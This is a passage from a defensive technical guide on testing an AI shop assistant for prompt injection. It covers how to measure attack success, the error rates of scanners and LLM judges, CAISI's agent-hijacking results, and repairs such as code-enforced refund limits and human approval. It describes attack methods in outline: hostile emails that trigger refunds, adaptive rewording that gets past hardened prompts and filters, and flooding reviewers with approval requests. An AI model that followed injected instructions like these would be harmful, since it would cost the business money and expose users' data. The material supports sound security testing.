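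AutoPI needs no training. The developers would connect it by writing a small adapter that lists the scenarios, places each attack in the test mailbox, runs the assistant and checks the records. They need most of that code for their whole-application tests anyway.

On Qwen, AutoPI used 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, compared with 14.5 for PIMiner including training. But the number of attempts matters more than GPU time to a shop that pays a provider each time its assistant runs. For the shop's 24 scenarios, a full AutoPI search could take 12,696 runs of the assistant, and a sweep without rewrites could take 3,192. PIMiner would take at most 240, at ten attempts per scenario.

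The developers could start with a smaller sweep that tries one attack for each of the 34 techniques on each of six scenarios, which takes 204 runs. They should let each scenario continue after its first success, because otherwise the techniques recorded as successful depend partly on the order of the list. Refusals by the attacker LLM can also distort coverage. On IPI Arena, it produced no usable line in 24% of AutoPI's sweep attempts because it declined some of the goals, and the techniques in those attempts could look like ones that the assistant had resisted.

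## Deciding whether attacks succeeded, and how often

An attack success rate is the share of replies that a detector flags as successful attacks. If a scan of the shop's assistant produces 1,000 replies and the detector flags 100, the scanner reports a rate of 10%, whether or not those 100 attacks worked. A false positive is a flag on an attack that failed, and a false negative is a successful attack that the detector doesn't flag. A false positive usually takes a developer a few minutes to read, while a false negative can leave the shop with a weakness that nobody knows about.

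### Matching the detector to the failure

A check of recorded facts is more reliable than an interpretation of a reply, but some failures leave nothing to check except the reply.

| Failure | Suitable detector | How it can miss a success | How it can raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The private instructions leak | Search for the canary | The reply encodes or paraphrases the text | Almost never |
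| A customer sees someone else's order | Log of tool calls and their results | The log leaves out a tool | The lookup refused the request, but the check counted the call |
| Refund for undamaged goods | Payment records | The refund goes through after the check has run | The user's own task included a refund |
| Data sent out through a link | Log of the team's collecting server | Nobody opened the link during the test | A security program visited a link with no data in it |
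| Abusive reply | Trained classifier | The abuse is in an unfamiliar style | The reply quotes a customer's abuse |
| Promise of a discount | LLM judge with the written rule | The promise follows a polite refusal | The judge misreads the rule |

A few lines of code can prevent many of the canary search's misses. The program can ignore case, spaces and punctuation, and look for the canary written backwards or in Base64. Developers could also plant several canaries in different parts of the system prompt to catch more of the replies that would leave out a single one.

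String matching is much less reliable when the string isn't unique. Some jailbreak tests look for common refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a success. These tests record a success even when the model replies with nonsense or refuses in unusual words.

For the refund test, tool calls and payment records can lead to different conclusions about whether an attack succeeded. If a hostile email gets the assistant to request a refund but the refund code rejects it, the attack has manipulated the model's output without costing the shop any money. The developers should record both the request and the rejection, because payment records alone wouldn't show that only the refund code prevented the loss. Looking up another customer's order doesn't change any records, so the developers need the tool-call log for that test.

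A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort replies into categories such as harmful and harmless. It suits common problems like abuse, but it hasn't been trained on the shop's discount rule. An LLM judge can apply that rule once someone writes it down. The judge's verdicts depend on both the model and its instructions, so *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which covers 37 models and five types of prompt, treats each combination of model and prompt type as a separate judge. Developers who reword the instructions need to measure the judge's errors again.

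### The Fujitsu comparison of 2024

Brokman and colleagues say they were the first to measure how often scanners' detectors are wrong. In the second half of 2024, they ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against Command R, LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, using about 5,000 prompts. They labelled 1,045 responses by hand and compared the labels with the scanners' verdicts. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest figures across the four models.

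| Scanner and type of attack | Prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks | 802 | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak, context and continuation | 2,852 | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak, harmful code | 252 | 46–82% | 14.5–18.3% |
| garak, gradient-based | 41 | 36–51% | 0.05–0.2% |
| PyRIT, jailbreaks | 310 | 7–30% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT, multi-turn | 20 | 9–45% | 0.1–22.7% |
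| Giskard, jailbreaks | 90 | 8–57% | 3.1–12.6% |
| Giskard, context and continuation | 100 | 16–40% | 0.2–15.6% |
| CyberSecEval, insecure code | 757 | 10–20% | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval, jailbreaks | 251 | 45–51% | 10.7–14.3% |

The smallest entries in the table look like mistakes. Brokman and colleagues labelled 60 of garak's gradient-based attacks, so a single wrong verdict would be 1.7% of that sample, yet the table lists 0.05% to 0.2%. These entries may be fractions with a percent sign added in error, in which case 0.2% means 20%. Brokman and colleagues call PyRIT's detectors the most reliable of the four, but if the percent signs are wrong, PyRIT and Giskard have about the same average error.

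The largest margin of error, 26.4%, is for garak's context and continuation attacks on Command R. Brokman and colleagues write that it corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks, but they don't give a formula connecting the two. The most likely explanation is that the percentages have different denominators, with 26% of all labelled responses wrong and 37% of the successful attacks missed. For example, if 54 of 100 attacks succeed, a detector that misses 20 of them and wrongly flags six of the 46 failures is wrong about 26% of all responses but misses 37% of the successes. The 37% could also be the error rate for one particular attack within the group.

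Under either reading, the 26% seems to be the share of verdicts that were wrong. It is not a margin of error in the pollster's sense, which describes chance variation in the sample. It was larger than the 23% success rate that garak reported for those attacks. If the same share of verdicts was wrong across the whole scan, the true success rate could have been as low as 3%, if every attack garak flagged as successful had actually failed, or as high as 49%, if all of them had succeeded.

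String matching failed over differences as small as a change in punctuation. LLM judges handled context better but sometimes gave irrelevant reasons. One judge checked whether the target had a specific safety mechanism and missed that the target had avoided the attack altogether. Brokman and colleagues attribute CyberSecEval's errors to the difficulty of recognising unsafe code. They recommend combining string matching with LLM judges.

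All four tools have changed since 2024, so the table is a poor guide to which is most accurate now. Its error rates may have been too low even then, because Brokman and colleagues left ambiguous responses out of the labelled sample, and a detector in daily use has to judge those too.

### Newer studies of judges

The choice of judge can change the measured success rate more than most security fixes do. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on the same 596 responses, each labeled by three people. The responses came from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests with its own trained classifier.

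The classifier flagged 97% of the responses that people considered harmful, but about one in six of its flags was false. The three small LLMs that Gao used as judges had fewer false flags in most cases but caught only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful responses. Gao's figures imply an attack success rate of about 45% by human judgment, 53% by the classifier, and 36%, 8% and 3% by the LLM judges. The largest LLM judge had only seven billion parameters and Gao didn't tune the judges' instructions, so a frontier model with a careful prompt might do much better.

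Gao also added a one-sentence refusal to the start of harmful responses that the detectors had correctly flagged. The LLM judges reversed 39% to 88% of those verdicts, while the classifier reversed fewer than 1%. Assistants can also produce such replies without anyone adding the refusal. The shop's assistant might say that it can't offer discounts and then promise 10% off "just this once". The developers should include a few such replies when they test their judge.

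Judges can also accept replies that have no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a test of judges that grade answers to questions, GPT-4o accepted answers containing only punctuation up to 35% of the time. Grading answers is a different task from spotting attacks, but it takes five minutes to check that a new judge doesn't flag a blank reply, an error message or a plain refusal as a successful attack.

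Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the worst results for automatic judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four open models in five ways and collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By their counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). They then tested four other detectors on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and these did little better than chance. For one model, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified only 45% of the responses to undisguised requests, compared with 90% of responses in Gao's test.

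Much of that gap probably comes from the choice of responses. Schwinn and colleagues left out every response that the first judge had considered safe, including the many plain refusals that any detector would classify correctly. Gao used a set that HarmBench's developers had built to validate their own classifier, so the classifier may have scored higher than it would on new attacks. A judge that does well over a whole scan can therefore still perform close to chance on the difficult replies, where the shop most needs it to be right.

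A panel of judges doesn't fix this. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the detectors nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes splitting the judge's one open-ended decision into several simpler tasks, which reduces false alarms but misses more successful attacks. The experiments used only small models. These studies also deal mostly with harmful content, so the shop's developers have to measure for themselves how well their judge recognises an improper promise of a discount.

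### Auditing a detector and correcting its rate

An audit measures a detector's sensitivity, the share of successful attacks it flags, and its specificity, the share of failed attacks it leaves unflagged. Suppose the shop's developers label 200 replies to attacks that try to get a discount. If the judge flags 63 of the 100 replies that break the rule and leaves 95 of the 100 harmless ones unflagged, its sensitivity is 0.63 and its specificity is 0.95.

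Two people should label each reply without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's label, then settle their disagreements. They need a written rule and some practice. Schwinn and colleagues required outside labellers to pass a ten-example quiz before starting. Even careful readers make mistakes. In Gao's study, one of the refusal sentences that fooled the judges sometimes fooled a person too.

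The flags in a later scan come from two groups, the successes that the judge catches and the failures that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. If the judge flags 100 of 1,000 replies, the corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.63 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.58, or about 8.6%.

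| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 54 | 32 | 86 |
| Attack failed | 46 | 868 | 914 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The judge's total of 100 is fairly close to the corrected total of 86 only because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Almost half of the flags are false, and more than a third of the real successes are among the unflagged replies, which nobody would normally read. The formula estimates how many attacks succeeded but can't be used to identify them.

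Both Gao and Schwinn et al. use a simpler correction, which multiplies the observed rate by the share of flags that are correct. Here that gives 5.4%, which corresponds to the 54 confirmed successes. This removes the false flags but doesn't add back the 32 misses, so it suits a detector that rarely misses a successful attack. Gao warns that it won't correct the rates from LLM judges with low sensitivity.

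The corrected rate is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for chance variation in both the scan and the labelled sample. With the shop's 200 labels, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 15%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because nearly all the replies are failed attacks, so a small change in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the number of false flags. If the true specificity were 0.97, the corrected rate would be 11.7%, and at 0.93 it would be 5.4%.

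The developers should therefore label more failures than successes. With 900 labelled failures and the same 100 successes, the interval narrows to about 5% to 13%. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten of each, estimating the judge's error rates from those, and then dividing the remaining labels to narrow the interval as much as possible.

If the judge flags only 30 of the 1,000 replies, the formula gives a negative rate, because a judge with a specificity of 0.95 should raise about 50 false alarms on 1,000 harmless replies. The 30 flags are therefore no evidence that any attack succeeded. Lee and colleagues set negative rates to zero.

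For a single scan, the developers can estimate the number of successful attacks without the formula by reading all 100 flagged replies and a random 225 of the 900 unflagged ones. Suppose they confirm 54 of the flags and find eight successes in the random sample. Because the sample is a quarter of the unflagged replies, each of those eight counts as four, and the estimate is 54 + 32 = 86 successes. The developers have to label 325 replies, but they don't have to assume that the judge makes the same mistakes in this scan as it did in an earlier one.

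That assumption is riskiest when developers compare two models or two builds, because the formula doesn't account for one's replies being harder to judge than the other's. Suppose the true rate rises from 10% in the old build to 12% in the new one, but the new build adds so many polite refusals to its replies that the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.63 to 0.40. The observed rate drops from 10.8% to 9.2%. If the developers correct both rates with the old sensitivity, they get 10% for the old build and 7.2% for the new one, so they report an improvement even though the assistant has become less safe.

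*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data, where judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. On the biology questions, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. With a shared correction, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The shop's developers should label some replies from each build and check that the judge's error rates are similar before using one correction for both. In the refund test, they can avoid the problem by checking the payment records, which don't depend on how the assistant phrases its reply.

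### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt on a scenario has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in 100. A customer could type 100 messages in an afternoon, so a patient attacker will probably succeed, even though a 1% success rate may look reassuring in a report.

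The formula works for a single scenario's success rate but not for an average across scenarios. If each of the shop's 24 scenarios has a 1% rate, the developers should expect attackers to break 63% of them within 100 attempts each. If half the scenarios have a 2% rate and the other half are immune, the average is still 1%, but ASR@100 is only 43%. If one scenario has a 24% rate and the rest are immune, the average is again 1%, but ASR@100 is 4%. The developers should therefore count broken scenarios directly. They have to do this anyway for a search like Tree of Attacks with Pruning, because each of its attempts depends on the ones before it.

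False alarms add up in the same way. Suppose the assistant never fails, but the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. After 100 attempts per scenario, the scanner will report that it broke about 63% of the scenarios. Schwinn and colleagues describe this problem with Best-of-N. This attack makes many small random changes to a request, sometimes 10,000, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks they tested and the lowest after they corrected for false flags. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. In the shop, a person can read the flagged reply before the scenario counts as broken.

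A scan with no successes doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound. This assumes a perfect detector. With a sensitivity of 0.63, the bound rises to about 1.6%, because some of the 300 apparent failures may have been successes. An assistant with no flags in 300 attempts could still be more likely than not to fail at least once in the next 100.

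### The US government's agent-hijacking tests

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of how much new attacks and repeated attempts can change a measured success rate. The institute used AgentDojo to attack an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on that benchmark. It first had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios, and a team that writes its own checks should expect bugs in them too.

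The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, although the model hadn't changed. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, so the team hadn't just fitted them to one set of emails.

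CAISI's staff then looked at five attacker goals separately. The simplest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The others were to run a malicious script, pass on a login code, send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and send a ransom demand after stealing and deleting the user's five largest files. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely between goals. The script attack worked often and could give an attacker control of the computer. The file theft rarely worked, but a single success would be disastrous for the user.

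When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of working on each attempt, all of them would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The 80% figure therefore suggests that success rates varied widely between attacks. For instance, both averages would result if a fifth of the attacks never worked and the rest worked on 71% of attempts. Developers learn most from repeating attacks that work only some of the time, because a single attempt can easily give the wrong impression.

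Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. In a more recent public competition, which CAISI helped to analyse, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model.

### Comparing two builds

Suppose a scan of the shop's old build has 12 successes in 200 attempts, and a scan of the new build has five in 200. The success rate has fallen from 6% to 2.5%, but this is only weak evidence that the new refund rule reduced the risk, because there are just 17 successes in total. If the builds were equally vulnerable, each success would be about equally likely to come from either scan, like a coin toss. In 17 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 12 to five happens about 14% of the time.

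The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 7.4-point improvement to a 0.4-point deterioration, so the new build is probably better, but there may have been no change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 6% to 2.5%, the developers would need a little over 500 attempts per build. This sample size matters if the shop wants to use scan results to decide whether to release a build.

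The developers can learn more from 200 attempts by sending the same 200 stock attacks to both builds and checking which results changed. If all five attacks that work on the new build also worked on the old one, seven attacks have stopped working and no new ones have started. Seven coin tosses all land the same way only 1.6% of the time, so this is much stronger evidence of an improvement. If the five are all new, 12 attacks have stopped working and five have started, and the evidence is no better than before. The developers should also read those five, because the new rule may have created a weakness.

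These calculations assume 200 different attacks. If the developers send ten attacks 20 times each, they learn a lot about those ten but very little about any others. All 12 successes on the old build might come from one email that works 60% of the time. A rewording that happens to defeat that email would reduce the success rate to zero without making the assistant any safer against other attacks.

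Statisticians estimate the loss with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per attack and ρ measures how alike the results of one attack tend to be, from 0 (no more alike than chance) to 1 (identical). With 20 repeats and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so 200 attempts give about as much information as 30 independent ones. Similarly, if a clean scan consists of 300 failed attempts, 30 for each of ten attacks, the 1% bound holds only for those ten attacks.

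The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the existing results and measures how much the answer varies. Fiedler draws whole test items, keeping both models' results for each item together. The shop's developers can likewise draw whole attacks, keeping all of an attack's repeats on both builds together. If they can run only 200 attempts, they will usually learn more from 100 attacks with two tries each than from ten attacks with 20 tries each.

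## Fixing a finding and testing the fix

Suppose a scan reports that a hostile email got the shop's assistant to refund an undamaged kettle. An employee had asked the assistant to deal with the email, which presented the refund as a step to complete before replying. The developers should reproduce the finding, confirm it by hand, rate it by what an attacker gains, find the cause, choose a repair and retest. If they edit the system prompt first, they won't know how often the attack worked before the edit, so they can't tell whether the edit helped.

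### From a report to a cause

To reproduce the finding, the developers restore the test mailbox and payment records and run the same email 20 times against the same build. If seven runs end in a refund, they can compare that rate with the repaired build's. If none do, the attack could still work up to about 14% of the time, so they should keep the finding open.

They should also run the task 20 times with the attacker's line deleted, because an assistant can make mistakes without an attacker. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open models on office and industrial tasks. With no attack and no defence, the smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of runs, and the larger one in none.

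A person should then read the tool calls and the payment record. In one study, a researcher checked 100 runs by hand, and the team found that its program had counted a model as hijacked just for reading a secret file, although the attacker wanted the file emailed out. The team corrected the rule before calculating its results.

A success rate is a poor measure of the damage an attack can do, so Aljumaily and colleagues also rate the harm of each action from 0 to 10. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, deleting a file 7 and sending out confidential data 10. In a simulation where the model obeyed every attack, a list of permitted tools let 92% of attacks succeed, with an average harm of 7.1. Permissions limited to the user's task let 23% succeed, but the average harm was 0.7 because the remaining attacks could do little more than write false reports.

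The shop can rate its findings by the worst outcome, who can attempt the attack, how often they can repeat it, and whether the shop can undo the damage. Anyone with an email address can try the refund attack, once for every order they place, and the money is hard to recover. A leaked system prompt that contains no passwords matters less, even if the canary appears in more runs.

To find the cause, the developers trace the attack from the email to the refund. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that records such a trace. For each vulnerability, the scanner lists the text the agent retrieved, the tools it called, the arguments it passed and what changed afterwards. When an attack fails, the scanner records the step at which it stalled. In one successful attack on a simulated Slack workspace, the agent invited outsiders because of hostile text in a channel's title.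 The channel contained no messages, so a filter on messages would not have stopped the attack.

The shop's trace shows that the assistant treated the email as an instruction and that the refund code then paid out without checking whether anyone had recorded damage. The developers can work on either failure, but only the second loses the shop money.

### Five possible repairs

The developers could reword the system prompt, filter the model's input or output, change the model, limit what the refund tool can do, or ask an employee to approve refunds. Aljumaily and colleagues tested several of these on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks per model for each defence.

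| Defence | Successful attacks, 1.5B | Successful attacks, 7B | Ordinary tasks completed, 1.5B | Ordinary tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Markers around outside data, plus a detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Strict checks on each call's arguments | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
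| Permissions limited to the user's task | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |

The detector stopped every attack on the larger model, but none of the limits in code stopped them all. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and nobody had rewritten them to get past the detector. The case for limits in code depends on what happens when an attacker changes the text, which this test didn't measure.

### Rewording, filtering and changing the model

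A reworded prompt takes minutes to write. The one in *INFUSE* (2026) puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow only that task, and repeats that instruction after everything the model reads. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a stricter system prompt reduced o4-mini's unsafe tool calls from 96% to 40.5% on fixed attacks. The user's request also changed, so the stricter prompt may not account for the whole reduction.

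Attackers can reword their text too. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) reports that a hardened prompt cut the success rate of injections from 61% to 14%, but attacks written to supersede the new prompt raised it to 43%. Even 14% is too high for refunds. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends five emails at that rate has a better than even chance of getting a refund.

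An input filter reads the email before the model does. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the PIGuard filter reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on a small Qwen model from 33.3% to 3.3%, but it also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.5% to 33.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time with the filter and 32.1% without it, on 40 cases chosen because the model was vulnerable.

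Filters can also block honest customers. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), changing the format around a text, for example by wrapping it in the JSON that tools often return, mainly made detectors flag more harmless input. A filter on the assistant's replies would not fix this finding, because the shop has already paid by the time the reply appears.

Changing the model can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested whether text on a web page could get browser agents to approve access their task had never mentioned. On the same pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the access in all ten runs and gpt-5.4 in four of ten.

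But a better result may only mean that the scanner's attacks are outdated. When He, Mitra and colleagues ran VeriGrey on AgentDojo, it succeeded in 67.8% of tests against Gemini 2.5 Flash and at most 0.7% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. ASPIRE succeeded in 52.4% of its tests on the newer model. The two tools' rates aren't directly comparable, because ASPIRE chooses its own goals and writes the user's request as well as the attack. Still, a team that upgraded to the newer model and scanned only with VeriGrey could easily conclude it had fixed the problem.

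### Limits enforced in code

The model can only request a refund, and the shop's code decides whether to pay it. If the code rejects every refund for an order that no employee has marked as damaged, an attacker who changes the model's request still can't get such a refund. However often the model follows the attacker's instructions, the worst it can do is the most harmful action the code permits. By contrast, *NOMOS* (2026) points out that defences that work only on the prompt or the model still let the tool run whatever call the model makes.

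The table shows that with permissions limited to the user's task, the larger model still attempted the attacker's action in 84% of runs, but only 8% of attacks succeeded. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, a check outside the model rejected the request in all 30 attack runs and let every authorised run finish. Permission limits can also make an unreliable model more useful. The smaller Qwen model completed more ordinary tasks with them because they blocked its own unauthorised actions.

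The shop can limit the refund tool in several ways. An employee who asks for an inbox summary doesn't need refunds, so the application can leave the tool out of that session. When a customer asks about one order, the application can restrict the tool to that order. A plain list of permitted tools would help much less, because it would have to include the refund tool for honest claims.

The check has to use facts that the attacker can't change. If the code relies on a "damaged" field that the model fills in, a hostile email can manipulate what the model puts there. The code should read the damage record directly. It also needs a limit on total refunds, not only on each one. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment into small pieces succeeded every time without a total limit and never with one.

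Careless code also leaves gaps. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 working variants of their attacks, using tricks such as adding a second recipient or writing a number as text. A simple version of the argument checks would have let 18 through, a stricter version six, and permissions limited to the task one. Yet the two versions of the checks did about equally well against the fixed set of attacks on the two Qwen models, so a stock scan might not show that the shop had written the weaker one.

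Code can enforce a rule only if it can detect violations. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) makes the same point about checks on tool calls, which help when the system's recorded state is enough to decide whether a call breaks a rule. All the attacks that got past the task-limited permissions on the Qwen models came from one task, in which the model was allowed to write a report and wrote a false one. In the shop, a hostile email might get the assistant to tell an employee that the kettle arrived broken. If the employee then marks it as damaged, the refund code will pay out as designed.

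### Human approval

Human approval suits decisions that code can't make, but people approve many requests they should reject. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 agent actions, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions.

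Other volunteers saw the user's original restriction, the exact action, and a sentence linking the action to earlier steps. They approved 24.2% of the bad requests. Volunteers who saw the same facts in a chronological log approved 32.5%, but that difference could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. However, the typical decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33, and approval of legitimate actions fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Half the requests in the study were bad, so an employee who sees one bad request in a thousand may be less alert than the volunteers were.

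Frequent approval requests make approval less useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. An attacker can also flood the reviewer with requests. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, flooding a simulated reviewer always succeeded without a limit on requests, and succeeded about half the time with one.

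In the kettle case, the developers should put the damage check and the total limit in the refund code, and require an employee's approval only for unusually large refunds. The approval prompt should show the damage record and who wrote it, the amount, and the email that led to the request. A clearer system prompt still helps because it reduces the number of bad requests that reach the code and the employee.

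### Overfitting to the scanner

If developers reword a prompt and rerun the scan until no attack succeeds, they have chosen the wording because it defeats those particular attacks. The last scan can't show whether the wording defeats any others. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, which means that a system does well on the examples used to adjust it and worse on new ones.

Filters overfit in the same way. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a classifier on 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts and measured its AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It scored 0.996 on new examples from the same collections but 0.912 on collections left out of training. The score fell partly because the classifier had learned to recognise the collections, for instance by their formatting. New wordings from the shop's usual attack library would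 therefore be too easy a test of a filter.

Training the model on attacks can also fail to protect it against attacks that the training didn't include. He, Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on fixed attacks and on attacks from RL-Hammer, which had clustered on two templates. Afterward, a family of attacks absent from the training succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

Damianakis and Psounis cite this result as a warning about narrow training, but the original paper's results are more mixed. The average attack success rate across the test families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. Those averages seem to include the two templates on which the training attacks had clustered, so the drop probably overstates the protection against new attacks. The share of ordinary tasks the model completed also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%. A five-point rise in one pilot experiment is weak evidence that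 training made the model more vulnerable, but it suggests that the protection failed to carry over to the family where it occurred.

A lower success rate also may not show how many vulnerabilities remain. He, Mitra and colleagues count a vulnerability as a distinct combination of harm, injection method and the place where the text enters. ASPIRE found 96 vulnerabilities in undefended agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash, then searched again with each of three defences in place.

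| Defence | How it works | Vulnerabilities found | Reduction | Success rate on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96 | | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 89 | 7.3% | 45.9% |
| PIGuard | Filters text that resembles an injection | 84 | 12.5% | 42.0% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with the user's request masked and compares tool calls | 78 | 18.8% | 51.0% |

MELON removed the most vulnerabilities while barely changing the success rate on AgentDojo. All six injection methods still worked under every defence. The reductions compare only totals, so a defended agent may have had weaknesses that the undefended agent did not. With Spotlighting, ASPIRE exploited 58 of the tools that take actions, up from 52 without a defence. On the office tasks, Spotlighting raised the success rate from 35.4% to 47.7%. The researchers suggest that Spotlighting's markers may have made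 the hostile text easier for the model to pick out, or that clear refusals may have helped ASPIRE find better attacks.

### The retest

Before starting a repair, the developers should set aside some techniques for the retest. With the shop's list of six, they might use four during the repair and save the other two, encoding and using another language, for afterwards. Retesting with a reworded version of an attack they have already used isn't enough, because a repair that works against similar attacks may not work against different ones. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), training a model on one family of planted sentences cut that family's success rate by 22.1 percentage points and a second such family's by 17.9, but cut the success rate of attacks based on Unicode characters by only 2.2.

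The retest should cover other entry points too. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that training early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions in text a user had pasted. So after a fix for emails, the shop should also test the chat window again.

The developers also need to run a new adaptive search against the repaired build, with the same attacker LLM and number of attempts as before. Attacks developed on the old build give little evidence of what an attacker could find on the new one. The developers should also repeat the legitimate tasks, including a refund for a kettle that did arrive damaged and an email with instructions the assistant ought to follow, such as a new delivery address. When He, Wang and colleagues inspected the failures of a model they had trained to resist injection, they found that it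 sometimes treated details from outside data that the user's task needed as unsafe and left the task unfinished.

Suppose the shop tries a reworded prompt and, separately, a damage check in the refund code.

| Test | Old build | Reworded prompt | Damage check in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds from stock attacks used during the repair | 12 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Refunds from held-out techniques | 9 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
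| Refund scenarios broken by a fresh adaptive search | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Legitimate refunds completed | 49 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

The two repairs look equally good in the first row alone. The other rows show that the attacks the new prompt stopped were mostly ones the developers had used while writing it, and that it also turned away honest customers. Small differences between builds need the statistical checks described earlier. The team should also decide in advance how much lost usefulness it will accept. Aljumaily and colleagues set their limit at ten percentage points.

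The developers can also test the damage check without the model by calling the refund function directly with an undamaged order. If the function pays out, no change to the prompt will fix the check. If it rejects the request, the adaptive search is still useful because it may find another way to get the money, such as store credit or a free replacement.

When a held-out attack succeeds, developers should use it to improve the fix. Its technique is then no longer held out, so the next retest needs a new one.

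## Placing scans in the development lifecycle

A retest checks one repair in one build. The shop's developers will keep changing the assistant, and any new prompt, tool or model can undo the repair or create a new weakness. They can't run a ten-hour search after every edit, and a one-minute scan isn't enough to justify a release. They therefore need a schedule that sets which tests to run after which kinds of change.

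### A schedule for the shop

The sizes in this table are a starting point for a small team.

| Stage | Trigger | Size | Owner | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat list | A proposal for a new feature, tool or data source | One meeting | The feature's lead developer | Scenarios, each with a failure event and a severity |
| Short stock scan | Any change to the prompt, code or settings | 20 attacks, three tries each | The developer who made the change | A pass or a block, with transcripts |
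| Nightly scan | Every night | 500 attacks, five tries each | A developer on a weekly rota | A list of differences from the last release |
| Adaptive and human testing | A release with a new tool, entry point or permission, and at least once a quarter | An adaptive search of all 24 scenarios, and two people for two days | Someone who didn't build the feature | A report and a named person's decision to release |
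| Rescan | A new model version, tool or data source | The nightly scan and a new adaptive search | Whoever makes the change | A new baseline |

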